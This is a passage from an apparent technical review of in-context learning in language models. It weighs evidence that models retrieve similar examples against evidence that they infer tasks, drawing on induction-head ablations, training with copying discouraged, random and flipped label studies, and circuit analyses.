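The main experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one with Hapax, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. To check whether removing that many tokens would weaken copying by itself, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that omitted the same number of positions per passage, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, they gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by most of a second copy and had it predict the next token. The ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, the random-masking model 93.5% and the Hapax model 13.3%, so the drop was caused by which positions Hapax omitted rather than how many.

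In the first two-way comparison, which left out the random-masking model, training continued to step 19,900. By then, the Hapax model's accuracy on random repetition was about a third of the ordinary model's (66% lower), up from about a seventh at step 5,000. The Hapax model therefore seems to have regained some ability to copy, even though training discouraged it.

Only one head in the Hapax model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps, whereas the scores in the ordinary model rose suddenly. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they would normally copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six heads still find the earlier occurrence, but they make a repeat less likely.

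Some of the remaining prefix matching may come from previous-token heads, which are also useful for other things, such as joining pieces of a word. When Şahin and colleagues copied activations that contained previous-token information into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase was small, but the heads that responded included two of the three strongest heads in the Hapax model. Because the two models started from the same random weights, these heads may have had a slight tendency towards prefix matching before training.

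### Results on abstractive tasks

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each. The tasks included changing verbs to the past tense, naming capitals and translating single words. To control for copied answers, they ran every task with both ordinary prompts and "target-excluded" prompts, in which no demonstration shares the query's answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard prompts | Hapax, standard prompts | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
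|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With standard prompts, the averages are close. The Hapax model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training. In two further training runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% on target-excluded prompts until step 3,000 and then improved together. If the abrupt appearance of induction heads had been a necessary first stage, the Hapax models should have improved later or not at all.

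FV heads also developed in the Hapax model, and removing them still hurt abstractive performance more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. FV heads therefore don't seem to need a strong induction stage, though the model did have some induction heads.

When the demonstrations no longer contained the right answer, the ordinary model's average accuracy on supposedly abstractive tasks fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. So about a quarter of its accuracy depended on having the answer in the prompt. Its accuracy at naming the instrument a musician plays, a task with only four possible answers, fell from 23.9% to zero.

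### Why the target-excluded comparison is unfair

In the second comparison, the model trained with copying discouraged led by 7 points and scored higher on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant. This seems to show that discouraging copying made the model better at in-context learning, but leaving out the right answer makes the demonstrations misleading as well as preventing copying.

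Sentiment classification has two labels, so if the query is a positive review and no demonstration may share its label, all five demonstrations must be labeled "negative". The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% on prompts built this way. A model that copies would fail on them, but so would one that inferred the most obvious rule, always answering "negative". This drop therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much the ordinary model copies.

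The Hapax model did the reverse and rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. A model that uses demonstrations as evidence should do better when some of them show the right label. The Hapax model probably avoids labels it has already seen. On a two-label task with only the wrong label in the prompt, this favors the right label even if the model ignores the review. The Hapax model's accuracy also rose on naming an athlete's sport, from 28.6% with standard prompts to 42.8% with prompts that left out the answer.

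The pattern was even clearer when Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, which had 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on 52.4 billion tokens. The Hapax model led by 25.2% to 23.0% with standard prompts and by 30.3% to 18.4% when the prompts excluded the answer. Without the answer, it won all 29 tasks where the difference was significant. But its accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% to 86.7% when the prompts stopped showing the right label. The three tasks based on whole passages account for almost 4 of the 12 points in its overall lead with the answer excluded.

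The best evidence comes from tasks where answers rarely repeat, so excluding repeated answers changes almost nothing. At 1 billion parameters, the Hapax model put 78.2% of verbs into the past tense with either kind of prompt, and the ordinary model 55.3%. On naming capitals with standard prompts, the Hapax model scored 42.3% and the ordinary model 29.6%. Avoiding the words in the prompt can't produce a past tense or a capital, so the Hapax model must have learned to do these tasks by some other means. Its lead doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at inferring the task. The ordinary model soon began repeating itself when left to continue a text, so it may have lost points on these tasks by repeating an earlier answer, a mistake the Hapax model would make less often.

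### Where discouraging copying did harm

The Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. When asked to pick the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. Among the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly, it did worse on all but one. The answer to most of these tasks is in the query, and training discouraged the model from copying, so it may identify the right word but not output it. The low scores therefore don't show that it can't find similar demonstrations.

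The collapse in classification with standard prompts matters more for the retrieval explanation, because the evidence for retrieval is strongest in classification. Besides doing worse on sentiment, the Hapax model assigned 5.6% of news articles to the right topic, compared with 32.7% for the ordinary model. But its 17.4% accuracy on sentiment is far below the 50% that random guessing between two labels would give. The models were free to write anything, so many of the Hapax model's answers were probably not labels at all. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that induction heads help to supply the set of permitted labels. To see whether Hapax also damaged the model's ability to choose between labels, experimenters would have to restrict the output to those labels, as Crosbie and Shutova did.

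Another limit of the Hapax rule is that it removes only exact repeats, so a model could still learn the looser matching that retrieval needs, such as treating "dull" as similar to "boring". Şahin and colleagues trained a model under a stricter rule that also omitted a token if both it and its predecessor were similar to an earlier pair, as measured by the angle between the vectors that first represent them. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and accuracy on random repetition was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% with standard prompts and 12.8% without the answer, though the model still named 29.1% of capitals and did better than the ordinary model at translation.

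That lower average could mean that approximate matching matters for abstractive tasks. But the stricter rule also discards much useful training unrelated to copying, and there was no random-masking control at 52.5%. Şahin and colleagues set the threshold so low that many merely similar token pairs count as repeats, and they treat this version as a stress test.

Other limits apply to the whole study. The models are weak, scoring about 20% on average and only 2% on tasks such as antonyms and translation from Polish. The demonstrations did help, since performance on most tasks improved between one demonstration and five. The main results come from one random seed, and two further runs gave similar trends but used different hardware and numerical precision. A much larger model might depend on induction for abilities that neither of these models has.

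### Token-loss difference mostly measures copying

Hapax also provides a check on token-loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues used to link induction heads to the abrupt start of in-context learning. In the two further training runs, token-loss difference in the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps and settled at about 0.42. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they then predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure, the Hapax models had no in-context learning, yet they learned the abstractive tasks at about the same time as the ordinary models.

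The negative values probably come from repetition. A passage has more earlier text to repeat by its 500th token than by its 50th, so a model that avoids repeats will make more mistakes later.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated token-loss difference using only passages where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them. The abrupt rise in the usual measure is therefore a rise in copying. Context still helps the models predict other tokens, but that benefit develops gradually.

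### Giving models extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, encouraging induction to see whether few-shot performance would rise. They inserted artificial sequences into one model's ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, half of the natural passages had one of these sequences in front of them, and that share fell steadily to zero by the end. A second model was trained with the repeated tokens in reverse order, a third with a random mix of forward and reversed copies, and a fourth on natural text only. All four were trained for the same number of steps, so the artificial sequences replaced some of the natural text.

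They did this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. On 14 standard benchmarks with three demonstrations, the type of training made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, for instance, forward copying gave an average of 23.9% and natural text 24.2%. Sabry and Belz also used 19 simple tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten demonstrations:

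| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With forward copying | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With backward copying | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

More than half of these tasks ask the model to pick an item from a list in the query. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with forward copying chose the first of three items correctly 52.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the model trained only on natural text, even though practice at copying seemed likely to help.

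Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening induction heads doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning, but their largest models don't really test this. They write in the abstract that extra practice at forward copying reliably increased induction activity, but they measured the opposite at 1 billion parameters. Among the highest-scoring heads in each layer, 12 had a positive induction score in the model trained on natural text and only 6 in the model trained with forward copying. The natural-text model's induction heads also appeared in earlier layers and had higher early peaks. So the model with more induction activity performed better, as the retrieval explanation would predict.

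The practice only slightly increased induction activity in the smaller models. The best-performing copying variant had 5 induction heads against 3 at 0.13 billion parameters, and 8 against 7 at 0.5 billion. The smallest model is also a poor test because its accuracy didn't fall when Sabry and Belz shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so it wasn't using the pairing of inputs and outputs. That leaves the 0.5-billion-parameter model as the only fair test, and its accuracy fell with forward copying alone and rose slightly with the mixture.

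The deficit at 1 billion parameters may have little to do with induction. Forward and backward copying lowered accuracy by about the same amount, although backward copying produced almost no backward-copying heads. All three copying variants were also worse at predicting natural text. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that training on less natural text may explain part of the result.

Sabry and Belz also disabled the strongest induction heads in each finished model. At 1 billion parameters, this reduced the natural-text model's accuracy on the 19 tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they disabled random heads. In the model trained with forward copying, the reductions were 14.5% and 2.6%. They infer that natural text produces induction heads that the model depends on more, while extra copying practice produces redundant ones. However, they didn't exclude FV heads from those they disabled, so losing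 FV heads may explain some of the reduction. Even with its strongest induction heads disabled, the natural-text model would score about 16%, slightly more than any of the copying-trained models scored with all their heads working.

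## Can models give answers that no similar example supplies?

Even a model whose training discouraged copying can name a capital or form a past tense that isn't in its prompt, but it learned capitals and past tenses before it was given the prompt. To test whether a model can learn a new rule from the demonstrations, researchers use made-up numerical functions or change what the labels mean. Numbers are especially useful because they put an exact limit on what retrieval can produce.

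### The limit of a weighted average

Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 8 and 4 with 14, and then asks what goes with 10. The pairs follow the rule *y* = 3*x* + 2, so the answer is 32. When outputs are numbers, the weighted vote of the retrieval explanation becomes a weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

An average of this kind must lie between the smallest and largest outputs in the prompt, here 5 and 14, however the model measures similarity. Since 4 is the closest input to 10, a model that strongly favours close matches would answer about 14. Adding a demonstration that pairs 9 with 29 would bring the answer closer to the correct one, but the answer would still be wrong.

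The limit comes from the restrictions on the weights. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, also predicts by adding up weighted outputs. For *x* = 10, its weights on 5, 8 and 14 are about −1.86, −0.21 and 3.07, which gives 32. These weights add up to 1, but two are negative, and they don't follow similarity, since the demonstration furthest from the query counts for much more than the middle one. Attention heads could together produce negative weights if one head added what it read and another subtracted it. But to get the right weights, the model would have to account for how all the inputs are spread out, which would amount to fitting a line.

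A defender of retrieval can reply that later layers may transform whatever an attention head retrieves. The head could fetch 14, and the layers after it could add 18. Retrieval would then still be one step, but this reply concedes most of the dispute, because the similar example no longer supplies the answer by itself. The 18 is three times the distance from 4 to 10, and the model can find the 3 only by comparing demonstrations. After that, it doesn't matter which demonstration the model retrieved, because it could equally well start from 5 and add 27. In the capitals task, the transformation might come from training instead, but then the model has recognised the task.

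### Small transformers trained on linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer (12 layers, 9.5 million parameters) from scratch only on problems of this kind. Each prompt used a new random linear function that turned 20 numbers into one, and the model had to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. The researchers then tested it on functions it had never seen.

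Errors are scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Twenty demonstrations are just enough to determine the 20 unknown weights, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Averaging the outputs of the nearest demonstrations did far worse. The transformer also couldn't have been relying on remembered functions, because it was trained on about 32 million of them and using the best match would have given an error of about 0.2.

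To test for nearest-neighbour search more directly, Garg and colleagues made the query unlike every demonstration. Each of the 20 input numbers kept the same sign across all the demonstrations, but could have either sign in the query. The errors were 0.062 with 20 demonstrations and 0.004 with 40, about three and seven times what they were without this mismatch, so Garg and colleagues' claim that it doesn't affect the model isn't quite right. But the errors are still much too small for a model that averages its nearest neighbours.

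Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, doubt that such models have really learned linear regression. They trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form *ax* + *b*, like the one in the example above, with *a* and *b* drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They then tested the models on functions with a wider spread. The table gives squared errors for a model with 12 layers and 8 heads:

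| Standard deviation of *a* and *b* in the test | Transformer | Average of the 3 nearest outputs | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 7.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

The transformer beat nearest neighbours on familiar functions but did much worse on steep ones. Nearest neighbours is a stronger baseline here than in Garg and colleagues' experiment, because dozens of points on a single line leave few gaps. Naim and colleagues found that every model's outputs stayed between a maximum and a minimum, apparently close to the most extreme values in its training. Linear regression has no such bounds, so the models weren't using it. They weren't picking out near neighbours either, since attention in the last layer was spread almost evenly over the demonstrations. They seem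 to have learned a method that uses the whole prompt but works only within the range of their training.

Both experiments show what a transformer can learn when trained only on functions. Language models are trained on text, where such problems are rare, so they must be tested separately.

### Learning rules in language models

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 demonstrations of a random function and asked for its value at a new point. They compared the models with copying the output of the nearest input and with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that is given in advance how smooth the functions tend to be and makes close to the best possible predictions. The language models' errors were well below those of copying and generally approached those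 of Gaussian process regression with more demonstrations. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fit functions rather than only retrieving earlier outputs.

However, copying was a very weak opponent in this experiment, because the outputs contained so much random noise. If the nearest input is at distance *d*, the variance of the error from copying its output is

$$V(d) = 2\sigma_f^2 + 2\sigma_\epsilon^2 - 2k(d)$$

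where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the functions, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise, and *k*(*d*) measures how closely a function's values at that distance go together. It is never more than $\sigma_f^2$, so the error variance is at least $2\sigma_\epsilon^2$. According to the paper, both variances were 0.001, so copying has an error variance of at least 0.002. Always answering zero has an error variance of $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2$, which is also 0.002. So a model could match or beat copying here without learning anything about the function.

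A weighted average of several neighbours would do better than copying one, because much of the noise would cancel out. Gaussian process regression itself predicts a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, although some of the weights can be negative. The new points came from the same range as the demonstrations, so the models never had to extrapolate as in the *x* = 10 example. Akata and colleagues also found that the Qwen-3 models' predictions fitted best with functions that change over short distances, as one would expect if nearby demonstrations count most. These results rule out copying from a single neighbour but are compatible with retrieval from several.

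Off-by-one addition gives much clearer evidence. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum such as "3+3=". The right answer under this pattern is 7. They used numbers up to 999, and the right answer to the new sum never appeared as the answer to a demonstration. All six models improved with more demonstrations, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight. The models can't have copied these answers, and averaging the answers to unrelated sums would give the right one only by luck.

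Ye and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma-2 9B does off-by-one addition after seeing examples such as "1+1=3". By the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has worked out 2 as the likely answer. When 3 comes next, a group of heads records the discrepancy at that position. At the equals sign of the query, another group reads those records and shifts the model's own answer up by one. With single-digit numbers and 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the outputs those heads gave on ordinary sums. The model now gave the ordinary answer every time, so its accuracy fell to zero. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

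They also added the outputs of these heads and three weaker heads to prompts such as "2=2, 3=". This made the model favour 4. The heads therefore carry something like "add one", which applies to numbers that weren't in the original sums.

It's unclear whether this counts as task learning, because Gemma-2 could already add and count and only had to infer from the prompt that it should do one after the other. It did much worse when the extra step depended on a condition. In base 8, for example, 25 + 16 is 43, which a model can get by adding as usual and then correcting the result when the units add up to 8 or more. With 32 demonstrations, Gemma-2 was right 93% of the time when the ordinary answer needed no correction. When only the units digit needed correcting, it made the correction in 14% of cases, and when both digits did, in 16%. So it can learn a constant shift from its prompt, but it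 mostly failed to learn when to apply one.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), however, seems to show that models rely on similar examples. The researchers gave models examples of a rule for changing lists of digits, such as one that turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], and asked them to change a new list in the same way. With five demonstrations and lists of five digits, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% when every digit in every demonstration was within 1 of the new list's digit at the same position, and 49% when none was. Models were also better at applying rules than at stating them. Claude 3.5 gave the right result for 65% of new lists but the right rule for only 22%. Li and colleagues conclude that language models reason poorly from rules but well from similar examples.

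Similar demonstrations clearly help on this task, as the retrieval explanation predicts, but copying from them wouldn't work. In the paper's example, the query is [3, 4, 7] and the nearest demonstration turns [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7]. The right answer is [11, 11, 7], so getting it also requires working out how the output changes with the middle digit. GPT-4o also got about half the answers right with no near demonstration. And a model's activations may encode a rule, as a function vector does, even if the model can't describe it in words.

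Another experiment by Li and colleagues is hard to explain if the model relies on the nearest demonstration. They gave GPT-4o three demonstrations of a rule for three-digit lists, then altered one at random so that it broke the rule. Accuracy on new lists fell from 66% to 15%, whereas relying on the nearest demonstration should have misled the model only about a third of the time. The model apparently needed all three demonstrations to follow the same rule.

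GPT-4o's rules may work only on lists close to the query, though. When it answered a query correctly using near demonstrations, it was also right on more than 90% of other lists within a distance of 1 from the query, but in one setting it was right on only about half of all possible lists. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy, but models trained to reason step by step, which Li and colleagues didn't test, might do better.

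### Random labels

In classification, the right answer is usually in the prompt, so researchers can't rule out copying by asking for a new answer. They change the labels instead. The table shows how accurate three idealised models would be on a task with two labels if the prompt always contained a close match for the query. The first only copies the label of the closest demonstration, the second only recognises tasks it learned in training, and the third only learns the mapping in the prompt.

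| Labels in the demonstrations | Copying | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| All flipped | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Foo" and "Bar" | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Copying and learning give the same accuracy in every row, so these tests can't tell them apart.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made the random-label test well known in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave 16 demonstrations in each prompt and scored each model's answers in two ways. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by no more than 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

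In several cases, models kept most of the gain from demonstrations even when every label was wrong. GPT-J kept 97% of it on multiple choice, and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in using demonstrations, kept 92% on classification. GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations. A model that copied the labels of similar examples would have done worse than chance.

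Min and colleagues also tested what the demonstrations contribute. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. So the models benefited from seeing the kind of text and the set of labels, as one would expect if they were recognising the task.

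These results are weaker evidence against retrieval than they first appear. In multiple-choice tasks, each question has its own set of answers, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't help even if that answer were correct. And on many classification datasets, several of the models were hardly better than chance with correct labels, so changing the labels couldn't lower their accuracy much.

Model size helps to explain why the labels mattered so little. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. In their own tests, small models given 8 demonstrations did hardly better with correct labels than with random ones, so recognition accounts for most of the gain there. But with 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with meaningless labels that consistently stood for the correct answers than with real labels assigned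 at random. Accuracy with meaningless labels also depended on the task, rising less steeply for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment.

### Flipped labels

If a prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", its examples conflict with what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested prompts with flipped labels on six datasets with two labels each, using 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below chance.

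Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the largest models tested, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels completely. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The larger models also lost little accuracy when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". On one of the harder datasets, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters performed at chance with these labels, while the 540-billion-parameter model performed well above chance.

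The large models were therefore doing more than recognising the task. However, they could have produced the flipped answers either by copying the labels of similar reviews or by following a rule such as "say the opposite".

The effect of model size doesn't settle the question either. Even two-layer models can have induction heads, so an inability to copy doesn't explain why small models fail to follow flipped labels. But they may not represent the reviews well enough to match them by meaning, or the associations they learned in training for the words "positive" and "negative" may outweigh what they retrieve.

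A model can also learn from how inputs and labels are paired and still not follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions. With flipped labels, its accuracy never fell below chance. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", though, it did better than ordinary PaLM, by 9.6 points in the smallest version. It could learn the mapping from the prompt, but it stayed closer to the labels' usual meaning when they had one.

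Later experiments also found that models resist flipped labels. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the longest prompts tested. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Retrieval alone has trouble explaining this resistance, because a wrong label is as easy to copy as a right one. Knowledge from training must also influence the answers.

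*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) claims that small models can't learn flipped labels. On two sets of film reviews, the models' answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is about chance and suggests that they failed to learn the new mapping. The paper also relies on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so on a task with two labels it is always zero and isn't evidence for the claim.

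*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that demonstrations improved the scores of transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two against flipped labels, though transformers improved the most. State-space models carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier positions. They have no attention heads and therefore no induction heads, so induction heads can't be strictly necessary for this kind of improvement. However, a model that classifies well will score badly against flipped labels before it sees any demonstrations, so some of the improvement could come from demonstrations that only make it less sure of the labels' usual meanings.

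Some papers that contrast learning with "retrieval" use the word to mean recalling knowledge from training, rather than retrieving similar examples from the prompt. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) finds that models predicting real-world quantities combine what they already know with what they learn from the demonstrations. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaces words in familiar tasks with other words. Models did slightly but consistently better when the substitutions followed a reversible key than when they didn't, and the paper treats the difference as a measure of learning. But two texts that share a word still share it after a consistent substitution, so a model that only looked for similar demonstrations could also do better with a reversible key.

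The random-label results and models' resistance to flipped labels are therefore the strongest evidence for recognition. The off-by-one sums are the best evidence that language models can learn a rule from the prompt, at least when it combines operations they already know. The results with flipped and meaningless labels show that large models also use the pairing of inputs with labels in classification, but they could do so by retrieving similar examples. Long prompts also bring the largest gains in classification with many labels, so the tests that rule out copying come mostly from tasks where retrieval was never the most likely explanation.

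## Does a broader definition of induction heads save the explanation?

Much of the evidence against retrieval concerns heads that match identical tokens. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, chose which induction heads to disable by measuring attention on repeated random tokens. A defender can reply that this test finds the wrong heads. Olsson and colleagues allowed for approximate matches from the start, and induction circuits can learn soft matching. If other heads match the query to demonstrations by meaning, class or the role a word plays, those heads could produce the gains, and disabling the heads that match identical tokens would show little.

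This is a good reply, and researchers have since found heads that fit each description. But a head can only match on class if another part of the model has already identified the class. As the definition broadens, more of the computation happens before any demonstration is retrieved, and some of that computation may be task inference.

### Matching on relations and roles

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related one. For example, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. They examined the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on 1,000 paragraphs annotated with seven kinds of relation, such as "part of" and "used for". For each relation, between 5 and 15 heads showed the pattern.

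A head like this could in principle attend to "Egypt" and make "Cairo" more likely, an answer that copying can't supply. But that would be task recognition, because the model learned the fact in training. Ren and colleagues also scored the heads only on words that had already appeared in the text, so they didn't test for new answers. Their evidence linking the heads to in-context learning is a correlation. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 4 billion tokens, as the ability to follow simple patterns in demonstrations.

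*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. Models rely on these heads to translate words, and on the literal induction heads, which copy single tokens, to reproduce nonsense. When the literal heads were disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. This supports the defender's claim that the usual test misses heads that copy meaning, though a model that translates a word still has to determine the target language.

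Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, go further and describe heads that match on roles. Their prompts follow the pattern ABA or ABB with random tokens. An ABA prompt might read "cat moon cat, pen rice pen, door lamp", which should continue with "door". No word appears in more than one example, so neither finished example resembles the last one in content. Llama-3-70B got 95% of these right after two examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose three stages:

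1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that it repeats. They pass on that word's position rather than its identity, so the second "cat" now carries something like "same as the first word".
2. **Induction.** In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the finished examples and predict which role comes next.
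3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example and raise the probability of "door".

Activation patching shows that the middle heads carry a word's role in the pattern rather than the word itself. A second prompt, "moon cat cat, rice pen pen, lamp door", follows ABB and has the same answer as the ABA prompt, "door". But when the researchers copied the middle heads' outputs from a prompt like this into the ABA prompt, the model shifted towards "lamp". Neither prompt's answer is "lamp", so the heads can't have been carrying the answer, but rather something like "repeat the second word". Disabling the strongest heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero.

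Despite their name, the middle "symbolic induction heads" don't support the retrieval explanation, because they carry out task inference. The finished examples serve as evidence for a rule, no example is a better match than another, and the model copies its answer from the query. The heads' scores barely correlate with prefix-matching scores (*r* = 0.13) but correlate strongly with FV scores (*r* = 0.82). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that these are essentially the same heads that produce function vectors.

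### A circuit that matches on class

The defender's best evidence comes from classification. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, outlined a three-step process in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The model encodes the meaning of each input at the token before its label, passes that meaning to the label token, and, at the end of the prompt, copies the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query.

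Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, identify the heads that perform such steps in three smaller models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt contains lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. In Qwen, the circuit works like this:

1. **Writer heads store the class.** About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the vector at the label. The vector at "bar" then holds both the label and the fact that it followed something unpleasant. In the "vintage cars" circuit, a previous-token head did this job with a token instead of a class.
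2. **Other heads classify the query.** Two heads do much of this at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao took these two heads' outputs from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class, the answer moved 40% as far as it did when they replaced the query itself.
3. **Reader heads find the matching labels.** About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
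4. **A gate opens the read.** Heads in early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Without a repeat, the readers direct most of their attention to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
5. **Brake heads counter recency.** The readers favour recent demonstrations. About two dozen heads lower the probability of the latest label, which offsets this.

Heads and other components in the last layers then turn what the readers collected into an answer.

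The readers are induction heads in a reasonable sense, because they match a stored key and copy the value beside it. To show that the key and the value are separate, Gao and Gao patched each on its own in the eight sharpest readers. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt affected the answer through the values, while changing a sentence's class but keeping its label affected it through the keys. They also say that the keys in layers 21 to 29 carry most of the effect of changing a sentence, but their appendix lists the same number for keys and values together, so the test on the eight readers is better evidence that the two are separate.

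The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels follows the weighted vote:

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + c}$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, *n* is the number in the query's class, *L* is the strength of the head's bias toward matches, and *c* accounts for the rest of the prompt, including the first token. If six of twelve demonstrations match, with *L* = 2 and *c* = 20, their labels get 63% of the attention. With constants fitted separately for each head, the formula described nearly all the relevant heads in Qwen and Llama on prompts with 12 demonstrations.

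It failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations, where it overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. One head in Qwen gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so the extra demonstrations mostly split a roughly fixed amount of attention. If this holds in longer prompts, many-shot gains can't come from these heads giving more and more total attention to the right label, though a longer prompt could still help in other ways.

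The gate also differs from a simple vote. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. One demonstration of a class can be enough, but only if other labels in the prompt repeat. A model that only looked for the closest match wouldn't need repeated labels. Gao and Gao suggest that repeated labels are evidence that the prompt contains a consistent mapping. A small transformer they trained from scratch supports this, since it developed a gate only when its training data penalised retrieval from prompts without repeated labels.

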